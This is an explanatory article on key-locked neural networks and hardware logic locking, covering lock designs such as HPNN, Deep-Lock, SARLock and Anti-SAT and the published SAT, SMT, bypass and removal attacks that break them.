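# Key-locked neural networks and attacks that unlock them

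## What a key-locked neural network is

A key-locked neural network, or locked model, is a neural network whose published weights perform badly unless a secret key corrects the computation. The owner may let anyone download the weights and keep only the key secret, usually in a chip or in a secure enclave (a part of a processor that the device's owner cannot read). A customer in effect pays for the hardware that holds the key. The idea comes from logic locking, which adds key-controlled gates to a circuit so that it computes correctly only with the right key. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) applied it to neural networks in a scheme named HPNN, and reported accuracy drops of 73 to 80% when the published model ran without the key.

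The motive for locking a model is mostly commercial. Training a good model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing, while copying one takes almost nothing. Owners are most exposed when a model runs on the customer's own device, because the weights must ship with the product. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of those, 41% stored their models without protection. Theft can cost the owner sales, and a thief who has the weights of a face-recognition model, for example, can also use them to work out images that fool it.

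### Weights, layers and neurons

A neural network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A neuron multiplies each input by a number, the weight for that connection, then adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation value, *z*, which an activation function turns into the neuron's output. The most important activation function for locks is ReLU, max(*z*, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The last layer has no activation function. Its outputs, called logits, are the scores the model uses to pick an answer.

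If a neuron has weights 2 and −1, a bias of 0.5, and both inputs equal to 1, then *z* = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the neuron passes on 1.5. If a lock reverses the sign of *z*, ReLU turns −1.5 into 0, and every neuron in the next layer that relies on this one receives 0 instead of 1.5. HPNN reverses signs this way, using one key bit, a binary digit of the secret, for each locked neuron.

Training sets the weights by many small adjustments, each of which brings the outputs on example data a little closer to the right answers. Fine-tuning continues this process from weights that already work, and usually needs far less data. Pruning means deleting weights, neurons or whole layers that contribute little. Networks tolerate a surprising amount of pruning. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on locks for large language models, cites a finding that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model performed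 only slightly worse after researchers removed a quarter of its layers. Fine-tuning and pruning are routine engineering techniques that people also use to attack locks.

### What the key does

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, give a formal definition. The trained model's parameters are numbered from 1 to *d*, and *S* is a small set of positions whose parameters matter a lot to the model's performance. The key is the list of pairs (*i*, *v*ᵢ) for every *i* in *S*, where *v*ᵢ is the true value of parameter *i*. The owner locks the model by setting those parameters to zero, and an authorised user unlocks it by writing the true values back. The lock is valid if the model's error without the key exceeds a threshold set high enough that the model is useless, and if the error with the key returns to its original low level.

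In that scheme the key consists of missing pieces of the model. Other designs derive the correction from a short secret, as in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (2026). Its recovery step must multiply one of a layer's output features by 1/α, where α is a number the owner chose when disguising the model. The owner splits this correction into two factors, 1/α = *e* · *k*, and puts *e* in the published weights. A standard cryptographic function derives *k* from a master key, and *k* reaches the user only inside an encrypted credential. Anyone who runs the published weights alone applies *e* without *k*, so the correction is incomplete.

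### Watermarks, encrypted files and locks without keys

A watermark is a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour that lets an owner later show that a copy is stolen, but it doesn't stop the thief from using the copy. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built both a watermark and a lock from a detector neuron, which they insert into an image model and which responds strongly only to a special trigger. The detector alone is a watermark, because the owner can present the trigger to a suspect copy and look for the response. To make a lock, they add disruptors, which spoil the model's internal values unless the detector's signal switches them off. The locked model works properly only on pictures with a small trigger patch in the corner. In their survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, Shi, Liu and colleagues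 (2026) class locks as access control and watermarks as attribution, and they list a shortage of preventive defences for models among the gaps in their field.

Encrypting the model file protects the weights only while the file is in storage or on its way to the customer. An ordinary processor cannot multiply by encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them first, which leaves the plain weights in memory. (Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but it requires too much computation for most practical purposes.) Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models and searched the memory for the decrypted versions. They succeeded with 66% of the protected apps they tested, using methods they describe as unsophisticated, and the 18 distinct models they recovered were in use in 347 apps. *TensorShield* (2025) likewise treats a memory dump as an easy way to obtain weights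 that needs few resources. However, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, a study of more than 200,000 Android apps found that techniques for reading models out of memory worked on test set-ups but often failed on real apps. Even so, one success is enough to put a copy of a model into circulation.

With a locked model, a memory dump should yield only the locked weights. *Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with software product keys, where a program checks the key once and then runs freely. An attacker can bypass the check, or wait until it has passed and copy the working model. Deep-Lock has no separate check, but encrypts each weight individually and applies the key again for every query. The distinction between locking and encryption is less sharp here than the comparison suggests, however, because Deep-Lock decrypts its weights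 to answer each query. The decrypted weights exist briefly, so the scheme's security depends on how well the place where they are decrypted is protected.

An owner could instead run the whole model inside an enclave, but enclaves have limited memory and slow the computation down. Wang and colleagues also point out that an enclave protects a model only while the model is inside it. They treat enclaves and locks as complementary, with the enclave protecting the key and the lock making a leaked copy of the weights useless.

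The word "lock" is also used for methods that have no key. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, use it for a method that leaves a model fully usable but makes it very slow to fine-tune. Such methods are meant to stop people from retraining an openly released model for harmful ends, whereas a key lock is meant to stop unauthorised people from running the model. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, also make retraining harder, by replacing parts of a language model with deep, narrow substitutes that need far more memory to train than to run. They trace the term "model locking" to Rosati's work of 2025, though Alam and colleagues had already used it in 2020 for locks with keys. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight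 Safety*, proved that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of keyless locks, including their own, though doing so increases the size of the model linearly.

Some schemes restrict only some of a model's uses or abilities. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) uses a secret mask that marks which weights to update. A user needs the mask to fine-tune the model well, but not to run it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a key that reorders about 5% of a language model's parameters. The model works as an ordinary language model without the key and gains further abilities with it. This lock is partial because the published weights perform badly only at what the owner has held back. In one experiment, the keyed version of a 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish, while the public version showed no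 improvement in it.

### What the attacker has

Under the usual threat model, the attacker knows the network's architecture, has all the locked weights and understands how the lock works, but doesn't have the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system must stay secure even when its whole design is public. In the LLA paper, Li and colleagues even assume that customers, cloud companies and network operators are all working together.

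Depending on the paper, the attacker may also have two other resources. One is a thief dataset, a small set of examples similar to the owner's training data. Alam and colleagues require only that the examples be sufficiently similar, and in their tests they gave the attacker 10% of the actual training set. The other is an oracle, a correctly unlocked copy that the attacker can query but not inspect. Assuming an oracle is modest, since anyone who buys a licensed device has one. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues let the attacker query the oracle with any input, a reasonable number of times, and read the logits or final outputs. They assume the attacker has no training data. Attacks that use an oracle are called oracle-guided, while those that use the locked model without an oracle are called oracle-less, whether or not they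 use data. In the LLA experiments, oracle-guided attacks did better than oracle-less ones under otherwise equal conditions, so withstanding only oracle-less attacks is weaker evidence that a lock is secure.

The attacker cannot read the key. It may be stored in tamper-proof memory or a dedicated security chip, or the device may derive it from a PUF (physical unclonable function), which turns tiny manufacturing variations in a chip into a secret unique to that chip. For LLA, Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not run other models on the licensed hardware, and Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that break the enclave. These are strong assumptions, because even a good lock no longer protects the model if someone extracts the key from a chip.

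### Two ways to win

The attacker can recover the key or make the model usable without it. Both routes also exist for circuits. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues list resistance to removing or bypassing the lock among the aims of logic locking. If someone cuts the lock out of a stolen adder, the adder is useful only if it adds every pair of numbers correctly, and no training procedure can repair it if it doesn't. A neural network was produced by training, so more training may repair it. The repair doesn't have to be exact, because a classifier that is right 94% of the time is nearly as valuable as one that is right 95% of the time.

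In 2024, Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier, a ResNet, with HPNN's lock on 196 randomly chosen neurons. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it scored 95.2% with the correct key and averaged 94.9% with random wrong keys, so an attacker could have ignored the lock. A simple learning attack on the same network recovered only 57% of the key bits, barely better than guessing, but still reached 95.1% accuracy. On a much smaller network for handwritten digits, however, 128 key bits were enough to bring wrong-key accuracy down from 98.1% to 7.5%.

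High accuracy is enough for an attacker who only wants to pirate the model. Fidelity, the share of the secret that an attack recovers correctly, matters when the attacker wants an exact replica, for instance to prepare inputs that will deceive the original model where it is deployed.

### What a lock has to pass

With a wrong key, a network's accuracy should be close to that of guessing, about 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. Wang and colleagues report 1.02% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. Papers usually give an average over random keys. Li and colleagues used 16 keys in their 2024 experiments, and Alam and colleagues used 100 in theirs. An average can hide individual wrong keys that work fairly well, and an attacker needs only one. When the LLA researchers left one step out of their lock and tried 100 random keys, the language model still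 performed fairly well with some of them.

The lock must also withstand both kinds of attack, and a low fidelity score alone doesn't show that it can, as the ResNet example demonstrates. It must also run with little overhead. LLA adds less than 0.1% to the computation for 7,168 key bits. Deep-Lock, which has to decrypt every weight, caused little delay on two small networks but a clearly larger delay on a network of 1.25 million parameters. That was in software that processed the weights one at a time, and dedicated hardware would be faster.

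The last test is how much the stolen weights help the attacker. An attack should take more effort than training a new model from scratch on the same thief dataset, and the results of a fine-tuning attack are hard to interpret without that comparison. For example, Alam and colleagues cite a result for HPNN in which an attacker with 10% of the training data fine-tuned a locked CIFAR-10 model to 78.53%. If a new network trained on the same data does as well, the locked weights did not help the attacker. If it does much worse, they helped a lot. Deep-Lock did better on this test because fine-tuning never raised the model's accuracy above guessing. No lock can hold an attacker below the accuracy of a new network trained on the thief dataset, because he can always discard the locked weights and train one.

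Sakamoto and colleagues exclude from their threat model any attacker who has the resources to train an equivalent model from scratch or to distil one, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of the old. They are discussing keyless locks, but the same limit applies to a key lock once the attacker has an oracle to imitate. In the LLA paper, Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power might use distillation to replace the entire locked block in their own design.

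## How circuits are locked and how the SAT attack finds the key

Most companies that design chips do not manufacture them, because a fabrication plant is too expensive. *SMT Attack* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of $5 billion for a new plant in 2015. Designers therefore send their plans to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that is often in another country. The foundry needs the complete plans to make the chip, and from them it can reconstruct the netlist, which lists every logic gate and the wires between them. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Zhong and Guin, 2022) describes two main threats. A dishonest foundry can make more chips than ordered and sell the surplus, or someone in the supply chain can copy and resell the design. A rival without the plans can also buy a finished chip, open it, photograph its layers and trace the circuit.

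Other protections, such as watermarks, do not prevent the foundry from cheating. Camouflage, which uses gates that look alike under a microscope, hinders a rival who photographs the chip, but the foundry can tell the gates apart using the manufacturing masks. With logic locking, the foundry makes chips that do not work properly without a key and returns them to the designer, who loads the key into a tamper-proof memory on each chip. Any surplus chips the foundry keeps stay locked.

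### XOR and XNOR key gates

*EPIC* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) proposed a lock that became the model for many later ones. The designer picks wires in the circuit and inserts a key gate into each, which takes the wire's original signal and one key bit as inputs. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, so a key bit of 0 lets the signal through unchanged and a key bit of 1 inverts it. An XNOR gate does the opposite, letting the signal through unchanged when the key bit is 1. HPNN's sign flips apply the same idea to neurons.

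Consider a small circuit with three inputs, *y* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*. A designer could put one XOR gate after the AND gate and another at the output:

*y* = (((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) OR *c*) XOR *k*₂

The correct key, written as *k*₁*k*₂, is 00. Key 01 gives a wrong output on all eight possible inputs, key 10 on the four where *c* = 0, and key 11 on the four where *c* = 1. The output corruption, the fraction of inputs on which a wrong key gives a wrong output, is therefore 100% for key 01 and 50% for the other two wrong keys.

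In this form, the gates reveal the key, since an XOR gate means 0 and an XNOR gate means 1. The tutorial *Logic Locking* (Guin and Subramanyan, 2019) shows the same flaw in a lock made of AND and OR gates, whose key anyone can read off the netlist without querying a chip. Designers usually run the locked netlist through synthesis software again, which rewrites it as an equivalent circuit and blends the key gates into the logic around them, but this leaves traces. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack, SAIL, that learns to undo the rewriting and predicts key bits with 67 to 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

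### Why 2ⁿ keys looked like security

A lock with *n* key bits has 2ⁿ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits. An attacker who tested a billion keys a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. Modern ciphers rely on key spaces this large, which made it reasonable to expect the same protection from a locked circuit.

However, the number of keys only matters if an attacker has to try them one at a time. A good cipher is designed so that nobody knows a much faster way. Inserting key gates into an ordinary circuit doesn't ensure this, because every output the attacker observes on a working chip gives an equation that the key bits must satisfy, and a few well-chosen equations may determine the whole key.

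Rajendran and colleagues already showed this in 2012 with an attack that Guin and Subramanyan recount. They noticed that an unknown key bit resembles a common manufacturing fault, a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Chip makers use software to find inputs that expose such faults at the output, and the same software can find inputs that expose a key bit. In the small circuit above, setting *c* = 1 makes the OR gate output 1 whatever *k*₁ is, so the chip's output depends on *k*₂ alone. Once the attacker knows *k*₂, a query with *c* = 0 gives *k*₁. If every bit can be exposed this way, finding an *n*-bit key takes about *n* queries.

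The countermeasure was to place key gates so that they interfere with each other and no input exposes one bit by itself. For example, when *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the output of the small circuit shows only whether *k*₁ and *k*₂ are equal. That is no help to an attack that reads one bit at a time, but an attack that works on all the key bits together can use it.

### The attack step by step

*Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) uses a SAT solver for this joint reasoning. A SAT solver is a program that finds values that make a Boolean formula true, or shows that none exist. This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. But according to Guin and Subramanyan, modern solvers regularly handle formulas with millions of variables, and engineers have long used them to check chip designs.

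The attacker first turns the locked netlist into a formula. Solvers take a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with OR, and look for values that make every clause true. The standard translation introduces a new variable for each gate's output and adds a few clauses that describe the gate. An OR gate with inputs *p* and *q* and output *r* becomes

(*p* ∨ *q* ∨ ¬*r*) ∧ (¬*p* ∨ *r*) ∧ (¬*q* ∨ *r*).

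The first clause rules out an output of 1 when both inputs are 0, and the other two rule out an output of 0 when either input is 1. Because each gate adds only a few clauses, the size of the formula is roughly proportional to the size of the circuit.

Let *C*(*X*, *K*, *Y*) be the formula for the whole locked circuit, which is true exactly when input *X* and key *K* produce output *Y*. The attack runs as follows.

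1. Build two copies of the locked circuit that share the input *X* but have separate keys, *K* and *K*′, and require their outputs to differ: *C*(*X*, *K*, *Y*) ∧ *C*(*X*, *K*′, *Y*′) ∧ (*Y* ≠ *Y*′).
2. Ask the solver for values that make this true. If it finds some, the value of *X* is a distinguishing input, an input on which two keys that are still possible give different outputs.
3. Apply that input, *X*ᵢ, to the oracle and record the correct output, *Y*ᵢ.
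4. Add the answer to the formula as a constraint on both keys: *C*(*X*ᵢ, *K*, *Y*ᵢ) ∧ *C*(*X*ᵢ, *K*′, *Y*ᵢ). From now on the solver can only consider keys that agree with the oracle on *X*ᵢ.
5. Return to step 2, and continue until the solver shows that no distinguishing input remains.
6. Drop the requirement that the outputs differ, and ask the solver for any *K* that satisfies the collected constraints. This is the key.

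The pair of circuits in the first step is a miter, which engineers normally use to check whether two designs are equivalent. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022), another tutorial, explains that the solver searches for an input that makes the two outputs differ. In the attack, both halves are the same design, so any difference must come from the keys.

In the small circuit, suppose the solver first returns the input *a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0, along with keys 00 and 01, which produce different outputs for it. The oracle outputs 1. The table shows each key's output for this input and the next one.

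| Key *k*₁*k*₂ | *a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0 | *a* = *b* = 0, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |

The first answer eliminates 01 and also 10, even though the solver had not compared 10 with any other key. Keys 00 and 11 are left. They agree whenever *c* = 0, so the next distinguishing input must have *c* = 1. The solver returns *a* = *b* = 0, *c* = 1, and the oracle again outputs 1, which eliminates 11. The third round requires two remaining keys that disagree, but only 00 is left, so the solver reports that the formula has no solution, and the attack ends after two queries.

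Guin and Subramanyan compare the search for distinguishing inputs with a simpler attack that queries the oracle on random inputs and then uses a solver to find a key that fits the answers. The search solves two problems with the simpler attack. The first is that many random queries add no new information. In the small circuit, all four inputs with *c* = 0 lead to the same equation, *k*₁ = *k*₂, so an attacker could test half of all possible inputs and still not know whether the key is 00 or 11. The second, larger problem is that the attacker cannot tell when to stop, because two keys may agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next.

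### Why the loop ends and the key works

Each distinguishing input eliminates at least one key, as *Modeling Techniques for Logic Locking* (2020) points out. The solver has found two keys that give different outputs on that input, and the oracle's answer can match at most one of them. There are finitely many keys, so the loop must end.

The correct key survives every round because the oracle runs with that key, so their outputs always match. When the loop ends, all surviving keys give the same output on every input, including the vast majority that the attacker never queried. Every surviving key therefore computes the same function as the correct key, and the solver can return any of them.

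The key may still differ from the one the designer chose. Suppose the small circuit had no OR gate, so that the two key gates were in a row: *y* = ((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*₁) XOR *k*₂. Keys 00 and 11 would then both be correct, since two inversions cancel out. If the designer had chosen 00 and an attacker recovered 11, the attacker's fidelity would be zero, but the chip would work perfectly.

The attack is not guaranteed to be fast. In the worst case, each query eliminates only one key, and the attacker needs nearly 2ⁿ queries. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (2018) links the attack's practicality to the number of equivalence classes of keys, which are groups of keys that make the circuit behave identically. The attack is quick if the keys fall into few classes or if each query removes many classes at once.

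Zhong and Guin examined why a single query usually removes so many keys. One reason is that a gate's output can determine both of its inputs. If the attacker can infer that an OR gate's output is 0, both inputs must be 0, so one observation yields two separate equations about two parts of the circuit. An AND gate with an output of 1 has the same effect. Each query also reveals more when key gates affect several of the circuit's outputs. In their analysis, the number of queries grew roughly in proportion to the number of key bits, and adding key bits sometimes reduced it. This linear growth does not hold for every locking scheme, although they say it does. They also analyse locks designed to resist the attack, which require exponentially many queries unless the attacker first fixes part of the key in the right way. For the older XOR and XNOR locks, however, a longer key gave far less protection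 than the 2ⁿ possible keys suggested.

### What the 2015 tests found

Subramanyan and colleagues tested six published locking schemes and found all of them vulnerable. They recovered working keys for 418 of 441 locked circuits (95%), with few queries for each. The test set included harder circuits, such as multipliers and a circuit for the DES cipher. They also gave a partial version of the attack, which can reveal some of the key bits when the full attack fails. *NNgSAT* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the same attack, puts the time to break most existing locks at a few minutes or hours.

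The SAT attack also worked on locks built to withstand the 2012 attack. Each round still ruled out a significant number of keys, according to *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019). This is to be expected, because the attack does not need to isolate individual bits. It has since become a standard test for new locks, as *Late Breaking Results* (2024) notes.

The circuit that resisted best was c2670, a small one from a widely used set of benchmarks. Guin and Subramanyan trace the difficulty to a large AND tree, a group of AND gates that together output 1 only when all *n* inputs are 1. Suppose a designer puts an XOR key gate on each input of such a tree. For any given input, exactly one of the 2ⁿ keys makes the output 1. When the oracle returns 0, as it does on every input but one, the attacker eliminates only that key. Finding the right key takes about half of 2ⁿ queries on average, which is roughly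 two billion for 32 key bits.

Multipliers are hard for a different reason. Zhong and Guin studied c6288, a multiplier from the same benchmarks, and found that the number of queries still grew linearly with key length. The attack spent most of its time on the last round, in which the solver must prove that no distinguishing input remains. By then the attacker has all the answers needed to determine a working key and lacks only the proof that it works on every input. An attacker might well skip the proof and test the key on a large number of inputs instead.

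These two circuits suggested the two main defenses against the attack, which are to make it need more queries or to make each query harder to find. Designers built a series of new locks on these ideas, and several of them used AND trees as a basic component.

### What the attacker needs

The attack needs the locked netlist, an oracle, and a formula the solver can handle. The netlist is the easiest to obtain because a foundry has it from the start. Sisejkovic and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the locking method and which inputs carry the key.

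An attacker can usually buy an oracle, but this is harder when a company makes a chip in small numbers for a security-critical use and never puts it on general sale. Sisejkovic and colleagues give this as a reason to study oracle-less attacks. The attacker also needs fairly deep access to the chip, because the SAT attack works on combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their current inputs, and a real chip also has memory elements that carry values from one clock tick to the next. Most chips include a scan chain, which is test wiring that lets engineers load and read those elements. An attacker who can use it can treat the logic between the memory elements as separate combinational circuits and attack each one. Some designers have responded by blocking unauthorised access to the scan chain.

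The formula must express everything the key controls in Boolean terms. Unlike gates, a neural network's real-number arithmetic does not fit this form naturally, so the attack does not carry over directly to locked models. Even in circuits, a designer can hinder the attack by tying the key to something other than logic or by using structures that are too hard for the solver to handle.

### Extensions for harder circuits

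Ordinary SAT formulas cannot describe delay locking. Each key gate takes two key bits. One controls whether the gate inverts the signal, as in an XOR lock, and the other changes how long the signal takes to pass through. A signal must arrive early enough before a clock tick and hold steady briefly after it. The designer adjusts the circuit so that, on many paths, a wrong delay breaks one of these rules and makes the chip store wrong values. The plain SAT attack finds the bits that control inversion, but its formula contains nothing about time, so it leaves the delay bits at arbitrary values and the chip remains locked.

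Azar and colleagues broke this scheme in 2019 with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which combines a SAT solver with specialised programs, called theory solvers, for areas such as arithmetic or graphs. In this attack, a theory solver for graphs tracks the delays along the circuit's paths and rejects keys that break the timing rules. The attack found the keys in a few minutes. An earlier attack that used integer programming, a standard optimisation method, had left up to 39% timing violations. The SMT approach can also speed up attacks on ordinary logic locks by using a theory solver for bit strings to look for distinguishing inputs that eliminate more keys at once.

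Boolean formulas exactly describe large multipliers, AND trees and routing networks (blocks of switches whose settings depend on the key), but solving those formulas takes too long. A SAT solver assigns values to variables, works out the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In big, regular structures made from a single kind of gate, this search can go very deep, and one round of the attack may take millions of steps.

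NNgSAT, introduced by Azar and colleagues in 2020, uses a neural network to guide the solver through such cases. It represents the formula as a graph, with a node for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. The nodes exchange messages over many rounds, and the variable nodes gradually converge on values from which the attacker can read a likely solution. The researchers trained the network first to predict whether formulas have a solution, then on circuits containing small versions of the hard structures. During an attack, the network assists the solver when it takes too long on a distinguishing input. A conventional solver runs in parallel so that the combined attack is no slower than the original.

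On average, NNgSAT unlocked about 93.5% of the circuits that the plain attack had failed to unlock. The test circuits contained the same kinds of structure as the training circuits, so the figure may not hold for unfamiliar designs. When the network suggests a distinguishing input, the attacker can easily check it by running the locked circuit with the two suggested keys and comparing the outputs. However, the network's guesses cannot prove that no such input remains. The attack still needs a conventional solver for that proof, which is the slowest step on a multiplier like c6288.

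## Why stronger circuit locks were also broken

The SAT attack is fast because each distinguishing input usually rules out a large share of the remaining keys. After 2015, designers looked for locks in which each such input rules out only one key or a tiny fraction of the keys. SARLock and Anti-SAT, which both appeared in 2016, were designed to create this property, which a large AND tree happens to have.

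### SARLock and Anti-SAT

In *SARLock*, Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues added a comparator that flips the circuit's output whenever the input equals the entered key. A second comparator, with the correct key built in, blocks the flip if the entered key is correct. Each wrong key therefore gives a wrong output on exactly one input.

Suppose a designer locks the small circuit *y* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* this way, with 101 as the correct key. Key 011 gives the wrong output only when *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* = 1, and querying the oracle with that input rules out only that key. There are seven wrong keys, so the SAT attack needs seven queries. With *k* key bits it needs 2ᵏ − 1 queries, which for 64 bits would take about 585 years at a billion queries a second.

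Thornton (2026), in *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, confirmed this behaviour by counting the surviving keys exactly. For an eight-bit adder with this type of lock and a 24-bit key, the count started at 16,777,216 and fell by one with each of 300 random queries.

Anti-SAT, by Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Anti-SAT*, gets a similar result without storing the correct key in the circuit. It splits the key into two halves, *K*₁ and *K*₂, and combines each with the same *n*-bit input *X*:

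*Y* = *g*(*X* ⊕ *K*₁) AND NOT *g*(*X* ⊕ *K*₂)

Here ⊕ is a bit-by-bit XOR, and *g* is an AND tree, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. When *Y* is 1, it inverts a wire in the original circuit. If the two halves of the key are equal, both trees receive the same value, so *Y* is always 0 and the circuit works. If they differ, *Y* is 1 for exactly one input. In practice, the designer mixes XOR and XNOR gates so that the correct halves differ in a secret pattern. Each query eliminates all wrong keys that share one of the 2ⁿ values of *K*₁, so the attacker needs about 2ⁿ queries. Anti-SAT uses 2*n* key bits, twice as many as SARLock needs for the same protection.

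### Wrong keys that almost always work

Both locks are weak because a wrong key causes errors on so few inputs. A foundry that makes surplus chips with a 64-bit SARLock could load a random key into each and sell them. Each chip would fail on one input in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so most buyers would never notice.

A carefully chosen wrong key can be more useful to an attacker than the right one. In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) considered a dishonest foundry that makes locked chips for running neural networks. They trained the key as if it were one of the network's weights, until the errors fell mainly on one class of input. On their largest test chip, this key cut accuracy by 74% on that class and by only 1.7% on average elsewhere. A face-recognition system on such a chip could appear to work while misidentifying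 one person.

Designers responded by adding ordinary XOR key gates, which cause many errors, to a SARLock or Anti-SAT block, which resists the SAT attack. AppSAT, an approximate version of the SAT attack, weakens this combination. As *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2019) explains, it pauses the attack at regular intervals, tries random inputs on the oracle and adds the answers to the formula. It stops if the current key gives wrong outputs on only a small enough fraction of those inputs. Random inputs quickly expose the errors caused by the XOR gates, so the attack settles those key bits early. Only the SAT-resistant part remains, and an attacker can usually tolerate its errors.

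An attacker who wants a perfect chip can repair those errors. The bypass attack of Xu and Shakya (2017) starts with two arbitrary keys and uses a solver to list the inputs on which they disagree. Under SARLock, two wrong keys disagree on only two inputs. The attacker gets the correct outputs for both from the oracle, then adds a small circuit that detects the inputs on which the chosen key fails and corrects the output. The chip then works on every input, even though its key is wrong. Xu and Shakya found that the bypass added minimal hardware and delay on a wide range of circuits and SAT-resistant locks. *SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions* extends this to combined locks. Its attack identifies which key bits belong to which lock, solves the ordinary part with the SAT attack and bypasses the rest.

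### Cutting the lock out

Anti-SAT also has a more basic problem, which is that an attacker can remove it. The block outputs 0 whenever the key is right, so anyone who finds its output wire can replace that wire with a constant 0. *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT* (Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows how to find the wire statistically. In an Anti-SAT block, one tree almost always outputs 0, the other almost always outputs 1, and both feed the same AND gate. Ordinary circuits contain few gates with such lopsided inputs. The attack, which needs neither a key nor an oracle, estimates how often each wire carries a 1 and looks for the gate whose inputs are most skewed in opposite directions. It succeeded on every variant of the block and took less than two minutes on circuits of up to 22,000 gates.

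Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) was the main defense against removal attacks. The designer changes the circuit so that it gives wrong outputs on some secret, protected input patterns. A separate restore unit compares each input with the key and, if the key is right, corrects the output for those patterns. An attacker who cuts out the restore unit is left with the altered circuit, which still gives wrong outputs on the protected patterns.

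This helps only if those failures matter. With one protected pattern of 64 bits, the altered circuit is wrong on one input in 2⁶⁴, so a pirate could sell it as it is. Protecting more patterns causes more failures but makes the SAT attack faster, as Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*. In the flexible version of SFLL, with *c* protected patterns of *k* bits, a wrong key fails on a fraction *c*/2ᵏ of inputs. The probability that the SAT attack succeeds within *q* queries is about *qc*/2ᵏ, with *c* rounded up to a power of two. For *k* = 16, one protected pattern gives an error rate of 0.0015%, and the attack needs at most 65,536 queries. Raising the error rate to 1% takes 656 patterns, which lowers that maximum to 64 queries.

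Liu and colleagues tested this compromise on a simulated 80386 processor with a locked multiplier. They ran nine general programs, as well as neural networks for five image datasets. To cause a visible loss of accuracy in the most error-tolerant networks, they had to weaken the lock until the SAT attack needed only about 1,000 queries, which takes minutes.

### The trade-off between corruption and queries

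Other locks have the same conflict as SFLL. Liu and colleagues imagine a table with a row for every input, a column for every wrong key, and a mark wherever the key gives a wrong output. The average fraction of marked cells per column is the average error rate of the wrong keys, and the average per row is the average fraction of wrong keys that one input exposes. These averages are equal because both count the same marks. If wrong keys fail on an average fraction γ of inputs, a typical query eliminates at most a fraction γ of them, and the attack needs at least 1/γ queries on average. For the circuit with two XOR gates in the previous section, γ is 2/3, so the bound is 1.5 queries, and the attack took two.

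The argument assumes that the solver's inputs are typical. If a few inputs rule out far more wrong keys than the rest, an attacker who finds them can finish sooner.

This result says how many queries an attacker needs at a minimum. A standard argument from learning theory gives a number that is enough, for any lock at all. Suppose the key has *n* bits and the attacker queries the oracle on *m* random inputs. Consider a key that gives wrong outputs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that it agrees with the oracle on one random input is below 1 − ε. The probability that it agrees on all *m* is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−ε*m*). There are no more than 2ⁿ such keys, so the probability that any of them survives is below

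2ⁿ · exp(−ε*m*).

Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for ε gives

ε = (*n* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*.

With probability at least 1 − *d*, every key that fits all *m* answers has an error rate no higher than this bound. For a 128-bit key, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure and a 5% error rate needs (88.72 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 1,867, random queries. A 256-bit key raises the number to only 3,642.

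If every wrong key produces errors on more than 5% of inputs, those 1,867 answers almost certainly rule out all the wrong keys. A designer can prevent this by making the error rate extremely small, as SARLock does, but then a circuit with a wrong key gives the correct output on almost every input. A neural network lock cannot use this defense, because it is useful only if wrong keys cause many errors.

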